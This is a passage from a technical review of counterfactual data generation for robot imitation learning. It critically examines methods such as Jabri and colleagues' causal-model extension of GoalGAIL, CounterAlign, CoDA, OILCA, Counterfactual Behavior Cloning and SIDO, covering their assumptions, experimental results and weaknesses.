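averaged over the records, where d is the decoder and q is the encoder's distribution. The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt record. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from a standard normal distribution. The loss for the motivator autoencoder has the same form, with m as the code and (s, g, u) as the record to rebuild.

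Each round of training updates the noise autoencoder, samples a value of u for every record in the batch, and uses those values to update the motivator autoencoder. Jabri and colleagues first train both autoencoders on the demonstrations alone. Ten demonstrations are too few to reveal complicated patterns, so once the learner starts practising, the researchers continue training on the demonstrations together with the learner's latest attempts. They expect this to prevent overfitting and to work better as the attempts improve.

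### Changing the goal

The method then produces a counterfactual example from a recorded step (s, g, a) as follows:

1. **Abduction.** Put s, g and a through the noise encoder, and take the mean of its output as u.
2. **Intervention.** Add Gaussian noise to g to get a nearby goal g′.
3. **Prediction.** Put s, g′ and u through the motivator encoder, and take the mean of its output as the counterfactual motivator m′.
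4. **Action.** Let the learner's current policy choose an action a′ for m′.

The result is the example (s, g′, a′). The robot never carries out a′, so nobody finds out whether a′ would have brought the robot closer to g′.

The discriminator is trained to minimise

E[log D(s, g, a)] over the learner's steps and the counterfactual examples + E[log(1 − D(s, g, a))] over the expert's steps.

Each step in the learner's latest attempts gets one counterfactual version, so counterfactuals make up half of the learner's data. The learner receives D(s, g, a) as its reward, and DDPG updates the policy as in GoalGAIL. When the learner acts, it uses the average u over all expert and learner trajectories.

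### Why the counterfactuals go on the learner's side

Jabri and colleagues modelled the expert to get more of its behaviour, but they decided not to add the counterfactuals to the demonstrations because the counterfactuals were of lower quality. A discriminator trained to accept them would reward the learner for repeating their errors.

Jabri and colleagues also wanted to make it harder for the discriminator to tell the learner from the expert. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis link unstable learning in GAIL to how it computes the reward from the discriminator. At the start of training, the learner moves at random, so the discriminator can easily distinguish its behaviour from the expert's. If the discriminator gives nearly every attempt a value close to 0, those values don't show the learner which attempts were slightly better. Examples that resemble the expert's should keep the discriminator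 from becoming so confident. Jabri and colleagues hoped the added variety would also prevent mode collapse, in which the learner settles on a narrow set of behaviours.

Which side of the discriminator the counterfactual actions are added to matters less than where they come from. Suppose an expert passes an obstacle on the left 60% of the time, and a faulty model of the expert produces counterfactuals that pass on the left 70% of the time. GAIL settles when the discriminator's two sides have the same distribution. If the counterfactuals make up half of the expert's side, that side passes on the left 65% of the time, and so will the learner. If they make up half of the learner's side, the two sides match when the learner passes on the left 50% of the time, because the average of 50% and 70% is 60%. The learner overcorrects and ends up 10 percentage points from the expert, compared with 5 in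 the first case.

This doesn't happen if the counterfactual actions come from the learner's own policy, because they then change as the learner changes, and both can reach 60% together. (The calculation ignores any mismatch between the states and goals on the two sides.) So using the learner's policy in step 4 is an advantage when the aim is a good reward, though it would be a serious flaw if the aim were to predict the expert's behaviour.

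### What the experiments found

Jabri and colleagues compared their method with GoalGAIL on a simulated Fetch robot, which has a seven-joint arm and a two-fingered gripper. In the push task, the robot pushes a box along a table to a goal position. In pick-and-place, it grasps the box and moves it to the goal. In slide, it hits a puck so that the puck stops at the goal. The researchers gave each method 10 demonstrations per task and trained it five times with different random seeds.

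Their method learned faster and had a higher final success rate on all three tasks. On slide, even the expert succeeded at most about 60% of the time. Jabri and colleagues then repeated pick-and-place with 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 demonstrations. Their method outperformed GoalGAIL at every number, and its performance fell less with fewer demonstrations.

The success rates in this comparison range from roughly 75% to 100%, so both methods already succeeded most of the time with two demonstrations. The learning curves use ten test episodes per run, or 50 over the five seeds. A success rate of 90% from 50 episodes has a standard error of about four percentage points, even if we ignore differences between runs, so small gaps in those curves may be due to chance. The experiments also aren't evidence about human experts, because Jabri and colleagues don't say who or what produced the demonstrations.

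They examined the rewards on pick-and-place with 10 demonstrations. By the end of training, GoalGAIL's rewards for the expert's data centred on about 0.9, and their method's on about 0.6. For the learner's attempts, GoalGAIL's rewards were mostly above 0.5, while theirs covered the whole range. Their rewards also fluctuated less from step to step in the three trajectories they plotted (one from the expert, one successful attempt and one failure). They conclude that the counterfactuals prevent the discriminator from overestimating the reward.

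The drop from 0.9 to 0.6 is weak evidence of a better reward, because adding anything that resembles the expert's data to the learner's side would have a similar effect. For a given kind of step, the best possible discriminator outputs p/(p + q), where p is that step's share of the expert's side and q is its share of the learner's side. Suppose some movement makes up 6% of the expert's data and 2% of the learner's. The output is then 6/(6 + 2) = 0.75. If the movement also makes up 6% of the counterfactuals, adding them raises its share of the learner's side to 4%, and the output falls to 6/(6 + 4) = 0.6 even though the expert's data haven't changed.

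A lower reward isn't useful in itself either. In episodes of fixed length, subtracting 0.3 from every reward wouldn't change the best policy. The wider spread of rewards across the learner's own attempts is more promising, since the learner improves by repeating whatever earned more reward. But to show that the spread is useful, we would need to know how well the rewards separate good attempts from bad ones, and one success and one failure are too few to tell.

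### How far the motivator models the expert's choice

Training requires only that the "motivator" m contain enough information to rebuild s, g and u. It doesn't require m to predict the expert's action or the state the expert reached next, although the name suggests something that drives the action. The action affects m through u, which has to contain enough information to rebuild a. The same two losses could train the autoencoders on a robot's random movements and would still produce an m, even though there would be no subgoal to find.

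Jabri and colleagues argue that a policy that acts on m is less exposed to misleading features because u will absorb them, but the losses don't support this. To rebuild the state, m needs information about every part of it, including anything like the dashboard light that misled de Haan and colleagues' driving policy. The KL term limits how much m can hold, but it tends to remove whatever contributes least to the squared error, which may not be what the expert ignored.

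Abduction has a more basic problem. In a structural causal model with no hidden confounding, u should carry no information about s or g. Here the noise decoder has to reconstruct s and g from u alone, so training rewards the encoder for storing the old goal in u. The KL term penalizes this, but training has to balance that penalty against the reconstruction term.

This makes the answer to a counterfactual question ambiguous. For the expert on a line, with s = 2 and g = 10, one coordinate of u might be a copy of the goal. The motivator encoder could then compute m as g − s or as the copy minus s. Both give 8 here and agree on every other record, so the losses are the same for both. When we change g to 5 and keep u, the first gives m′ = 3 and the second still gives 8, so the counterfactual answer depends on which copy of the goal the network uses.

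Training on the learner's attempts adds to the difficulty. The autoencoders have no input indicating whether the expert or the learner made a movement, so they fit one mechanism to both. Early in practice, most of their training data may be the learner's random movements. Training on these helps the autoencoders learn to compress states and goals, but the resulting u and m no longer describe the expert in particular.

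Jabri and colleagues give no identifiability result, so even a version without these problems would need further assumptions to make its counterfactuals unique. The method also never produces the expert's counterfactual choice in a form that anyone could check. It produces m′, a code with no fixed meaning, and then a′, the learner's action. Neither shows where the expert would have moved the box under a different goal.

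With u fixed at its average, m depends only on s and g, so the trained learner has an ordinary goal-conditioned policy with an extra network in front. What the model inferred about individual occasions doesn't directly affect how the learner acts. The policy also trains with the average u, while the counterfactual examples use an inferred one. In those examples, the policy receives values of m that it hasn't trained on, so its actions may be erratic.

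### Which of these problems affect the reward

If the aim is only a better reward, the counterfactuals just need to help the discriminator learn which actions suit which goals. They don't have to be correct, so the missing identifiability result and the unclear meaning of m matter little.

Even the leak of the old goal into u may be harmless. If m′ follows the old goal, the policy chooses an action suited to g, and the method pairs that action with g′. The discriminator then usefully learns to reject an action that aims at the wrong place. If m′ follows the new goal, the example reflects how the learner currently pursues g′, so it is also reasonable to label it as the learner's.

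It matters more whether the examples are hard to tell from the expert's. Jabri and colleagues say they are, because they resemble the demonstrations at the level of the motivator, but the discriminator receives s, g′ and a′, not the motivator. The policy is random at the start of training, so a′ is more or less random whatever m′ is. The examples are therefore likely to be easy to recognise early in training, when an overconfident discriminator does the most harm.

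The states could make up for this if they came from the expert. In the text, Jabri and colleagues argue for generating counterfactuals from the demonstrations, since the model has learned the expert's behaviour. But their formula and algorithm both start from the learner's attempts. The difference matters early in training, because an expert's state with a gripper closed around the box looks nothing like the states a random policy reaches. Anyone who reimplements the method has to choose between the two versions, which could perform quite differently.

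The most important gap is that no experiment separates the effect of the causal model from that of plain goal relabelling. A baseline could give the learner's policy the state s and the new goal g′, set u to its average, as the policy does when it acts, and put the resulting action on the learner's side. This baseline would need no abduction and would differ from the published method only in the value of u, so comparing the two would show whether inferring u helps.

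Much of the benefit could well come from changing the goal. When the learner succeeds, the box is resting at g. Moving the goal slightly turns this into an example in which the box is resting just beside the goal, and the discriminator learns that the expert doesn't do this. This makes the reward more sensitive to near misses, whatever the value of u and almost regardless of a′.

The comparison with GoalGAIL also changes several things at once. The learner acts on m rather than on s and g, its discriminator has additional data, and the autoencoders provide features learned from both the demonstrations and practice. Jabri and colleagues attribute the improvement to the counterfactual data, but better features alone could speed up learning.

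It is also unclear whether Jabri and colleagues' reward includes a bonus for reaching the goal. Ding and colleagues add one and report that GAIL stops improving without it. Jabri and colleagues' equations contain only D(s, g, a), both for their own method and in their description of GoalGAIL. If they left out the bonus, their baseline was weaker than the original GoalGAIL, and the near-miss examples would have been especially valuable as a substitute. If they included it, the learner could have learned a lot without any demonstrations, and the comparison should have included reinforcement learning with hindsight alone.

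### Putting successful attempts on the expert's side

The method's developers moved on to a different problem. Jabri's doctoral thesis, *Towards Better Efficiency and Generalization in Imitation Learning* (2024), presents counterfactual goals as one of two contributions. The other is a way to find features that stay the same across environments, which is also the subject of *Invariant Representation Learning for Generalizable Imitation* by Jabri, Papadakis and colleagues. The method in that paper splits each observation into a state and environment-specific noise, alters the noise in whatever way most disturbs the inferred state, and trains the network to resist the disturbance. It uses GAIL but not a motivator or counterfactual goals.

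Kuang, Manso and Vogiatzis (2025), in *Goal-based Self-Adaptive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, also started from GoalGAIL, but added data to the expert demonstrations. When the learner reaches its goal, their algorithm looks for the demonstration with the most similar starting point and target. If the learner earned a higher total reward than that demonstration, or if no demonstration is close enough to compare, the algorithm adds the attempt to the demonstrations. Newer demonstrations eventually replace older ones.

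This avoids the quality problem that led Jabri and colleagues to keep their counterfactuals separate from the demonstrations. The robot carried out each added attempt and reached the goal, whereas nobody knows where a counterfactual action would have led. However, the learner must reach a goal before it can add data about it, and those data show how the learner reaches the goal rather than how the expert would have.

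On push and pick-and-place, again with 10 demonstrations and five seeds, the method learned faster than GoalGAIL. The demonstrations came from a partly trained network. Kuang and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning with hindsight but no demonstrations, and it too was close to the best possible performance by the end. Demonstrations therefore mainly speed up learning on these tasks, at least when the learner receives a signal for reaching the goal. Good results on them don't show that a counterfactual method can teach a learner something it couldn't discover by practising.

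Kuang and colleagues then used 200 demonstrations in which a person used a hand-tracking device to make a simulated robot hand rotate a block to a target orientation. The person found this difficult, and the block was at its target for an average of 24% of each demonstration, compared with 85% for a well-trained network. Most demonstrations were small, easy rotations. GoalGAIL learned faster than hindsight alone in the middle of training but had worse final performance. Kuang and colleagues' method learned faster throughout training and matched the final performance of hindsight alone.

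Predictions of the expert's behaviour for other goals would be most valuable, but are also hardest to make, when the human demonstrations cover only the easy goals. Jabri and colleagues create new goals by adding noise to existing ones, and a small change to an easy rotation gives another easy rotation.

### Wrong instructions as hard examples

Later work still alters goals to train a discriminator, but drops the causal model. *CounterAlign* (Kondoh, Ota and colleagues, 2026) does this for robots that receive written instructions. It pairs a recorded action with an instruction from another demonstration and trains a discriminator to recognise the mismatch. For instance, an expert's movement towards a bowl becomes an example of what not to do when the instruction is to open a drawer.

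Kondoh and colleagues call these examples counterfactual, but they don't predict what the expert would have done under the other instruction. They assume only that the expert would have done something else. This is a much weaker claim, and nobody has to infer any noise to make it. It is still sometimes false, because the same movement can serve two instructions. The method deals with this in several ways:

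- It replaces the instruction only with one whose demonstrations are moderately similar to the recorded step. A very similar instruction might still fit the action, and a very different one would make the mismatch too obvious.
- It also makes mismatches by keeping the instruction and replacing the action, again with a moderately similar one.
- When it replaces both, the new pair may well be correct, so it treats the pair as unlabelled and not as an error.
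- It adds a term to the loss that discourages the discriminator from giving extreme outputs, because otherwise the discriminator overfits and its reward becomes uninformative.

A second discriminator compares the expert's actions with the policy's, as in GAIL. The reward is a weighted sum of the logarithms of the two discriminators' outputs. Training uses only the recorded data.

Kondoh and colleagues applied this to π0.5 and tested it on LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that alters familiar simulated tasks. It helped when the benchmark moved the objects or changed the task, but made little difference when only the objects' appearance or the instruction's wording changed. They suggest that a policy can often pass the appearance and wording tests by replaying movements from its training. Unlike Jabri and colleagues, they added the parts of their method one by one. The table gives success rates averaged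 over the benchmark's four groups of tasks.

| Training | Objects moved | Task changed |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 26.8% | 24.8% |
| Reinforcement learning on the recordings, GAIL-style discriminator only | 37.5% | 31.3% |
| Adding mismatched instructions and actions | 38.8% | 31.8% |
| Adding the term against extreme outputs | 41.0% | 35.8% |
| Adding the unlabelled pairs | 37.5% | 40.5% |
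| Adding very similar instructions when estimating future reward | 40.8% | 41.0% |

Most of the improvement on moved objects came before any relabelling. On changed tasks, mismatched examples alone raised success by only half a percentage point. The larger gains on those tasks came after adding the unlabelled pairs and the term against extreme outputs. Each group's success rate comes from 100 trials, so differences of two or three points between rows may be due to chance, but a rise from 31.8% to 40.5% probably isn't.

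The term that penalizes extreme outputs addresses the same overconfidence that Jabri and colleagues hoped to reduce with counterfactuals, and it is much simpler to add than two autoencoders. Kondoh and colleagues didn't test it without the mismatched examples, so we don't know how much it contributes on its own. It would be a useful baseline for any method supported mainly by evidence that the discriminator's rewards have become less extreme.

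They also tested the full method on a physical robot in ten trials of each of four tasks, with the objects' positions and orientations varied. Compared with ordinary training of π0.5, it raised the average share of subtasks completed from 5% to 20% for moving cutlery between bowls, from 48% to 53% for stacking bowls, from 80% to 93% for putting clothes in a basket, and from 60% to 85% for placing dishes in a rack. This comparison doesn't show how much the relabelling contributed.

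Counterfactuals can also concern the objects a robot handles. *Null counterfactual factor interactions for goal-conditioned reinforcement learning* (Chuck, 2025) uses a learned model to predict how one object would have moved if another had not been there. A difference between the prediction and what happened indicates that the two objects interacted. Using these interactions made goal-conditioned learning up to four times as sample-efficient in tests that included robot air hockey and Franka Kitchen. We can check such a model against recordings in which the other object is absent, but we can't do the same for a prediction of what one expert would have chosen under a different goal.

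## Other ways to generate behaviour the expert did not show

Jabri and colleagues changed the expert's goal and tried to predict how its choice would change. Most other methods for generating training examples keep the goal the same. Some learn how the environment responds to actions and use this to create unrecorded situations. Another keeps the recorded situations but changes the expert's actions, and another shifts both the object and the expert's movement by a fixed rule. Their developers call all of these examples counterfactual, but they can be used to answer quite different questions.

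### Learning how the environment responds

Lu and colleagues modelled the environment with a structural causal model in which the next state is f(s, a, u), where s is the current state, a is the action, and u is whatever else affected the outcome. One network generates the next state from s, a and u, another infers all three from the next state, and a discriminator pushes the two to agree. To create an example, they infer u for a recorded step, replace the action with a random one, and predict the next state using the same u. This prediction is unique if f is monotone in u.

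Lu and colleagues tested this on a cart that has to balance a pole, using at most 250 short trials of random actions. A learner trained on both the recorded and the generated steps earned more reward than seven alternatives, especially when there were few trials. They also applied the method to the records of 15,656 intensive-care patients with sepsis. The resulting policy had a higher estimated value than the physicians' decisions, and recommended more vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) and less intravenous fluid. But the estimate came from networks trained partly on the generated data, and the researchers accept that only a real-world experiment could verify the policy's effect.

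Inferring u may matter less here than it seems. If u is independent of the state and action, as Lu and colleagues assume, the inferred values have the same overall distribution as fresh noise. An accurate simulator would then produce the same mix of examples without abduction. Using individual records is better justified in their personalised version, which infers a hidden factor that stays fixed for each patient or, in the cart experiments, the strength of gravity. Policies tailored to this factor beat the general ones under all five gravities tested.

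Recorded scenes can also be a source of new examples without a prediction of what happens next. Pitis, Creager and Garg (2020), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics*, give the example of billiards. While two balls are far apart, neither affects the other, so we can combine one ball's motion from one recording with the other ball's motion from another. Their method, CoDA, has three steps:

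1. Take two recorded steps and work out which objects could have influenced each other in each.
2. Find a group of objects that was independent of the rest in both, and copy its state, action and next state from one recording into the other.
3. Check the combined scene, and discard it if the swap has brought objects close enough to interact.

If n recorded steps each have m independent parts, the parts can be combined in nᵐ ways, so 100 steps with three parts each could give up to a million combinations. On two simulated robot-arm tasks, CoDA roughly doubled the speed of learning compared with hindsight relabelling alone. Objects counted as independent in these tasks if they were more than 10 cm apart.

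In a version of the video game Pong, a network learned which of the ball and two paddles were interacting. Pitis and colleagues compared training on recordings alone, on recordings plus three times as many recombined steps, and on both of these plus steps from a learned simulator. The table gives the average success for each.

| Recorded steps | Recordings only | With recombined steps | With recombined and simulated steps |
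|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 13.2 | 40.9 | 46.8 |
| 50,000 | 22.8 | 64.4 | 70.4 |
| 100,000 | 63.0 | 82.7 | 73.7 |
| 250,000 | 78.2 | 87.8 | 78.3 |

The simulator helped when recordings were scarce, but with 250,000 recorded steps, its errors cancelled the whole benefit of recombination. In another task, with bouncing balls, a network too inaccurate to generate next states was still good enough to identify which objects were interacting, so CoDA can work where a simulator fails.

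CoDA still depends on that judgement, and on objects obeying the same physics in both recordings. For example, if one room has an icy floor, we can't combine movements from that room with floor conditions from another.

*MoCoDA* (Pitis, Creager and colleagues, 2022) extended the approach to parts that share some of their causes. It replaced the recorded outcomes with predictions from a learned model in which each object's next state depends only on the things that can affect it. In the hardest test, a simulated robot had to sweep two boxes to the same side of a table with a hook. The recordings showed it sweeping only one box and leaving the other in the middle. A standard algorithm succeeded 0.7% of the time when trained on these recordings and 84.0% when trained on recombined scenes that covered the possible box positions evenly. With a model that ignored which objects affect which, it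 succeeded 26.0% of the time.

None of these methods predicts an expert's choices. A billiards player looks at the whole table before choosing a shot. If we rearrange the distant balls, the recorded shot will still send the cue ball the same way, but the player might have chosen another shot. This isn't a problem for Lu and colleagues or for CoDA and MoCoDA, because their learners can use a reward to judge actions in the new scenes. An imitation learner usually has no reward, so it needs another source of actions.

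### Generated states with a cloned expert's actions

Sun, He and colleagues (2023), in *Offline Imitation Learning with Variational Counterfactual Reasoning*, use a clone of the expert as that source. Their learner has a few expert demonstrations and many recordings of unknown quality, and cannot practise. They want to know "What action might the expert take if a different state is observed?" But the structural equation in their method, OILCA, describes the environment:

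sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ, u) + η

Here u stands for hidden conditions such as friction, and η is a small independent noise. A variational autoencoder infers u from a recorded step together with a label c, which might say which of several test conditions the step came from. OILCA then creates examples as follows:

1. Take a step from an expert demonstration and infer u.
2. Take a different state and action from the recordings of unknown quality.
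3. Put these into the model with the inferred u to get a new next state.
4. Let a policy cloned from the original demonstrations choose an action for the new state.
5. Add the new state and action to the expert's demonstrations.

Suppose one recording shows an expert pushing a block across a slippery table, and another shows a clumsy push on a rough one. OILCA predicts where the clumsy push would have sent the block on the slippery table. A policy trained by ordinary behavioural cloning then predicts what the expert would do next. The inferred u describes the table and contains no information about why the expert chose its actions.

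Without the label, different versions of u could explain the recordings equally well, like the rotated noise in the earlier example of points on a table. The label helps because u has a different distribution under each label, and a wrong version of u would have to fit them all. Sun and colleagues prove that u is identifiable, up to reordering its coordinates and transforming each one separately, under these conditions:

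- For each label, u follows a distribution from the exponential family, which includes the Gaussian. Its k parameters depend on the label.
- The statistics that define this family are twice differentiable.
- For a given state and action, f never maps two values of u to the same outcome, and its second-order cross derivatives exist.
- The noise η doesn't erase information about u. Formally, its characteristic function (a Fourier transform of its distribution) is zero almost nowhere.
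- There are k + 1 labels whose parameters differ enough. If we subtract the first label's parameters from each of the others', the k differences must be linearly independent.

Another theorem guarantees that training will find the true model, up to the same ambiguities, given unlimited data, a flexible enough encoder and a perfect optimiser.

The last condition on the list is demanding. If u has two coordinates, and the labels change the mean and variance of both, then k = 4 and we need five labels. Sun and colleagues used three labels in their own test of identifiability, but the condition required at least four, because u had two coordinates and the labels changed both variances and one mean. The method still recovered the noise up to a rotation and a change of sign, while a version without labels did not separate the coordinates well. So the labels helped, but the theorem doesn't cover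 this case. If it did, it would generally rule out a rotation.

A rotation or change of sign does no harm if it is the same for every state and action. The proof doesn't establish that it is, because it considers one state and action at a time. If the sign flipped between the expert's step and the one OILCA swaps in, the same value of u could mean "slippery" in the first and "rough" in the second.

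### How many generated examples it takes

The clone will sometimes choose the wrong action, and Sun and colleagues calculate how many examples would make up for this. Their bound is

2 ln(2H/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2κ)²),

where H is the number of policies the learner could end up with, ε is the error rate we are willing to accept, and δ is the probability of failing to achieve it. The clone's noise level κ is 0 if its actions are always right and 0.5 if they are random.

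With 1,000 policies, an error of 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.05, the logarithm is ln 40,000, or about 10.6. The bound is then about 2,100 examples for a perfect clone, 3,300 for κ = 0.1 and 53,000 for κ = 0.4.

It rises so steeply because noise makes good and bad policies look alike. A perfect policy disagrees with the clone's actions in a fraction κ of cases, and a policy that is wrong 10% of the time disagrees in κ + 0.1(1 − 2κ). Without noise, the two rates are 0% and 10%, but when κ = 0.4 they are 40% and 42%, so telling the policies apart takes many more examples.

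The calculation treats a clone's mistakes as independent, but they aren't. If the clone was never trained on a block near the edge of the table, it may make the same mistake whenever a block is there. All 53,000 examples would then contain this mistake, and the learner would become more confident in it.

Sun and colleagues also prove that a learner gets closer to the expert as the number of expert examples grows, and argue that OILCA supplies an exponential number of them. This overstates the gain, because making m new versions of each of n examples gives mn examples, not nᵐ. The theorem is also about examples of what the expert did, whereas the examples OILCA generates show what the clone would do.

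### What OILCA achieved

For the final stage of training, Sun and colleagues used an existing method in which a discriminator learns to distinguish the expert's data from the other recordings. The learner then clones all the data, giving more weight to steps that look like the expert's. The generated examples therefore serve both as demonstrations and as training data for the discriminator.

They tested OILCA on nine tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated machines and bodies to control, and nine from CausalWorld, where a simulated robot manipulates blocks. The labels were three kinds of random disturbance in the first and three changes to colour or friction in the second. On CausalWorld, they trained the learner under one range of conditions and tested it under another. The "expert" demonstrations were a sample of the highest-scoring episodes from machine policies, so no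 human experts were involved. These are some of the average scores:

| Task | Cloning the expert's data | Best alternative | OILCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control Suite: swing up a pole on a cart | 195 | 383 | 608 |
| Control Suite: run as a cheetah | 67 | 96 | 116 |
| Control Suite: insert a peg | 92 | 299 | 306 |
| Control Suite: walk | 29 | 167 | 377 |
| CausalWorld: reach | 281 | 480 | 977 |
| CausalWorld: push | 257 | 298 | 405 |
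| CausalWorld: stack blocks | 582 | 1,597 | 2,618 |

OILCA had the highest score on all 18 tasks. When Sun and colleagues tested the CausalWorld learners under the same conditions as in training, OILCA came first on eight of the nine tasks. The generated examples also improved two other imitation methods. One of them rose from 96 to 159 on the cheetah task, where OILCA scored 116.

These gains are large, but it is hard to see where they come from. On the cart task, a policy cloned from the only two expert demonstrations scored 195. OILCA uses the same kind of clone to choose its new actions, yet its learner scored 608. Adding real expert data instead of generated data raised this only to 622. Part of the explanation may be that OILCA uses the clone only for single steps, so the clone's errors don't compound. The other recordings may also have contributed a lot once the discriminator had better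 examples to learn from. We could test whether the structural model matters by skipping it and having the clone choose actions for states taken directly from those recordings. Sun and colleagues don't report this comparison.

### Correcting what the expert did

A person using a joystick to teach a robot arm to play air hockey will sometimes miss the puck, and a policy trained to imitate that person learns to miss it too. In *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, Sagheb and Losey (2025) keep the recorded situation unchanged and try to infer which action the person meant to take. They assume that each recorded action is the intended action plus an error, and that all the demonstrations express one consistent policy.

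For each recorded state s and action a, their method considers every action within a distance Δ of a. Call this set of candidates C. Let π be the learner's policy, and let π̂ be the same policy restricted to C and rescaled so that its probabilities add up to 1. The loss for the record is

−Σ π̂(a′ | s) log π(a′ | s), summed over the candidates a′,

which equals H(π̂) − log π(C | s). The entropy H(π̂) is low when the learner strongly prefers one candidate. The other term is low when the learner is likely to choose something in C. So the learner has to make up its mind while staying within Δ of what the person did, and nothing in the loss favours the recorded action over the other candidates.

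Suppose a person in nearly the same state steers by 4 degrees in one recording and 6 in another. If Δ is 0.5, no angle is close enough to both. If Δ is 1, only 5 degrees is, so the learner chooses it. If Δ is 3, any angle from 3 to 7 degrees is close enough, and the loss no longer determines which one the learner chooses. At Δ = 0 the method is ordinary behavioural cloning. When Δ is large enough to include every action, only the entropy term remains, and any policy that always takes the same action in the same state has the lowest possible loss.

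For the expert on a line, Pearl's procedure carried the missing unit over to the new goal. Sagheb and Losey's method would treat the missing unit as an error and try to remove it. That is right for a slip of the joystick, but the method would also wrongly try to remove a deliberate habit, such as stopping short of a fragile object. It also can't correct a mistake that everyone makes in the same way, because the simplest policy that fits the data will include the mistake.

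Twenty people demonstrated three simulated tasks: crossing an intersection without hitting another car, balancing a pole, and driving on a track using camera images. Sagheb and Losey also used 300 existing demonstrations from six people who made a simulated robot arm move a can. Their method generally performed better than ordinary cloning and two other methods for imperfect demonstrations. The exception was synthetic data in which most actions were perfect and the rest had random errors, where one of those two methods, which favours the most common action, sometimes did better.

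The same 20 people then taught a physical arm to play air hockey. Each practised for two to five minutes and recorded two minutes of play. Sagheb and Losey pooled the recordings and drew ten samples at each of five sizes, from 200 to 3,200 steps. They trained all four methods on each sample, so each method was tested 50 times. With their method, the arm hit the puck more often than with each of the others (p < 0.001) and took less time per hit. It also travelled a shorter distance per hit than with ordinary cloning or the method that favours common actions. The distance was no shorter than with the remaining method, but that method barely moved the arm.

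These results come from real people's mistakes, which is unusual in this area. However, every training sample came from the same pool, so the p-values describe variation between samples and games, not between people. The method that barely moved the arm was at a disadvantage because it was designed for data that identify the demonstrator.

On the three simulated tasks, performance with human data improved as Δ increased, then declined. Sagheb and Losey warn that a value much larger than the person's errors can make the learner worse than ordinary cloning, and they recommend starting low and raising Δ as long as performance improves. Choosing Δ this way requires testing the learner on the task, even though training uses only recordings.

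### Moving the object and the hand together

Sometimes we know enough about a task to write down how the behaviour should change. *Static In, Dynamic Out* (Shin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains robots to pick up moving objects using only demonstrations with stationary ones. Its method, SIDO, relies on the rule that the hand should end up in the same position relative to the object wherever the object is.

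The robot's policy plans 16 steps at a time and carries out the first eight before planning again. For most of the recorded plans made before the grasp, SIDO does the following:

1. Choose a random horizontal direction and shift the object's recorded position by the distance it would travel in 16 steps.
2. Leave the first point of the hand's path where it was, and shift each later point by a growing share of this distance, up to the full amount at the eighth point.
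3. Shift the remaining points by the full amount.
4. Train the policy to produce the new path when it receives the object's new position as an input. The camera images stay the same.

If the object moves 1.4 cm, the first eight points of the path move by 0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 1.4 cm. SIDO leaves one example in five unchanged so that the robot can still pick up stationary objects. When the robot is working, a separate predictor estimates where the object will be 16 steps later and passes that position to the policy.

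Nothing in this rule comes from fitting a model to data. (A more elaborate version also learns how the arm responds to commands, and adjusts the path so that the hand reaches the right place.) But the examples are counterfactual in much the same sense as the answer for the expert on a line. We can write the rule as

hand position = object position + r.

The recording gives r, the rule moves the object, and the same r gives the new position of the hand. These steps are, in order, abduction, intervention and prediction in a model with additive noise, using an equation that Shin and colleagues assumed.

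The counterfactual places the object somewhere else but does not make it move. With a moving object, a person might wait for it to come closer or follow it for a while before grasping, and no shifted demonstration contains either choice. Even for stationary objects, SIDO's rule may exaggerate how early people adjust, because it shifts the hand by the object's full displacement within eight steps. In the physical demonstrations, when the object was 10 cm further along, the hand's commanded position was on average only about 6 cm further along at the points where the robot would make a new plan, presumably because the hand was often still on its way.

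The method still often works well. In a simulated stacking task with the object moving sideways, it raised the success rate from 15% to 90%. On a physical arm, with demonstrations by human operators, the rate rose from 35% to 55% for a capsule moving along one axis and from 45% to 60% for a peach on a swaying tree. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the gains on the physical arm are four and three extra successes, respectively, and could be due to chance.

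Shin and colleagues also collected 64 demonstrations with a moving capsule, which took 2 hours 33 minutes because operators failed about 40% of the time. Collecting 64 demonstrations with a stationary capsule took 1 hour 49 minutes. A policy trained on the moving-capsule demonstrations picked up the moving capsule in one trial out of 20, while SIDO succeeded in five. However, that policy was given only the capsule's current position, while SIDO was also given a prediction of where the capsule was going. Giving both the prediction would show whether shifted demonstrations are better than human demonstrations with a moving capsule.

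### When generated data do harm

Generated examples used as extra demonstrations do the most damage where there are no real ones to contradict them, which is also where a learner needs them most. SIDO's problems usually arose in carrying out the shifted path. In a simulated task that required grasping a mug precisely, one type of policy succeeded 35% of the time without SIDO and 10% with it when the mug moved along one axis. The arm's actual path differed slightly from the commanded one, enough to miss the grasp. In the stacking task, the simple version's success rate fell from 90% to 5% when the object's speed rose from 2 to 6 cm per second, while the version that models the arm still succeeded 25% of the time. SIDO also ignores obstacles, so a shifted path could hit something the original path avoided.

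Adding too many examples seems less risky, at least for OILCA. On the cart task, scores levelled off at about 600 once the expert's side of the data was as large as the other recordings, and stayed there when it was ten times as large. Sun and colleagues didn't test how much worse the clone's actions could get before the extra examples did harm.

A discriminator can spread errors to data that were correct. OILCA labels its generated examples as expert data. If the clone often drops the block, the discriminator learns to treat dropping it as expert behaviour, and the learner gives extra weight to every recording in which someone drops a block. Jabri and colleagues label their generated examples as learner data, which risks penalising good behaviour instead, but their learner can keep practising. OILCA's learner has only the recordings, so it cannot expose the mistake through practice.

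Corrected labels are safest when the expert's actions vary only by accident. If there is a post in the road, for example, half the demonstrations might steer 10 degrees left and half 10 degrees right. With Δ = 10, straight ahead is the only direction within 10 degrees of every demonstration, so Sagheb and Losey's loss is lowest for a policy that steers into the post with high confidence. Ordinary cloning with the same kind of network would also centre its predictions on the post, but their wide spread would at least indicate a problem.

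Left and right are different decisions here, so the correction should apply only within each. If we first label the demonstrations by which side the driver chose, Δ can remove the wobble in the steering without changing that choice. Correcting the choice would need something other than a distance, because the physical distance between a kettle and a microwave doesn't measure how close an operator who reached for the kettle was to choosing the microwave.

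## Checking that the causal model does the work

Suppose a learner trained with counterfactual examples picks the right subgoal in 85% of trials, and one trained without them does so in 80%. The causal model may have caused the improvement, but any extra examples might have helped as much. To judge the result, we need to know what the learner's choices depend on, whether the counterfactuals are right, which part of the method produced the gain, and whether the gain persists when the hidden causes change.

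### Does the policy depend on the right variables?

The most direct test is to change part of the input and see whether the policy's action changes. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, do this for robot policies that take camera images. Their Interventional Significance Score works as follows:

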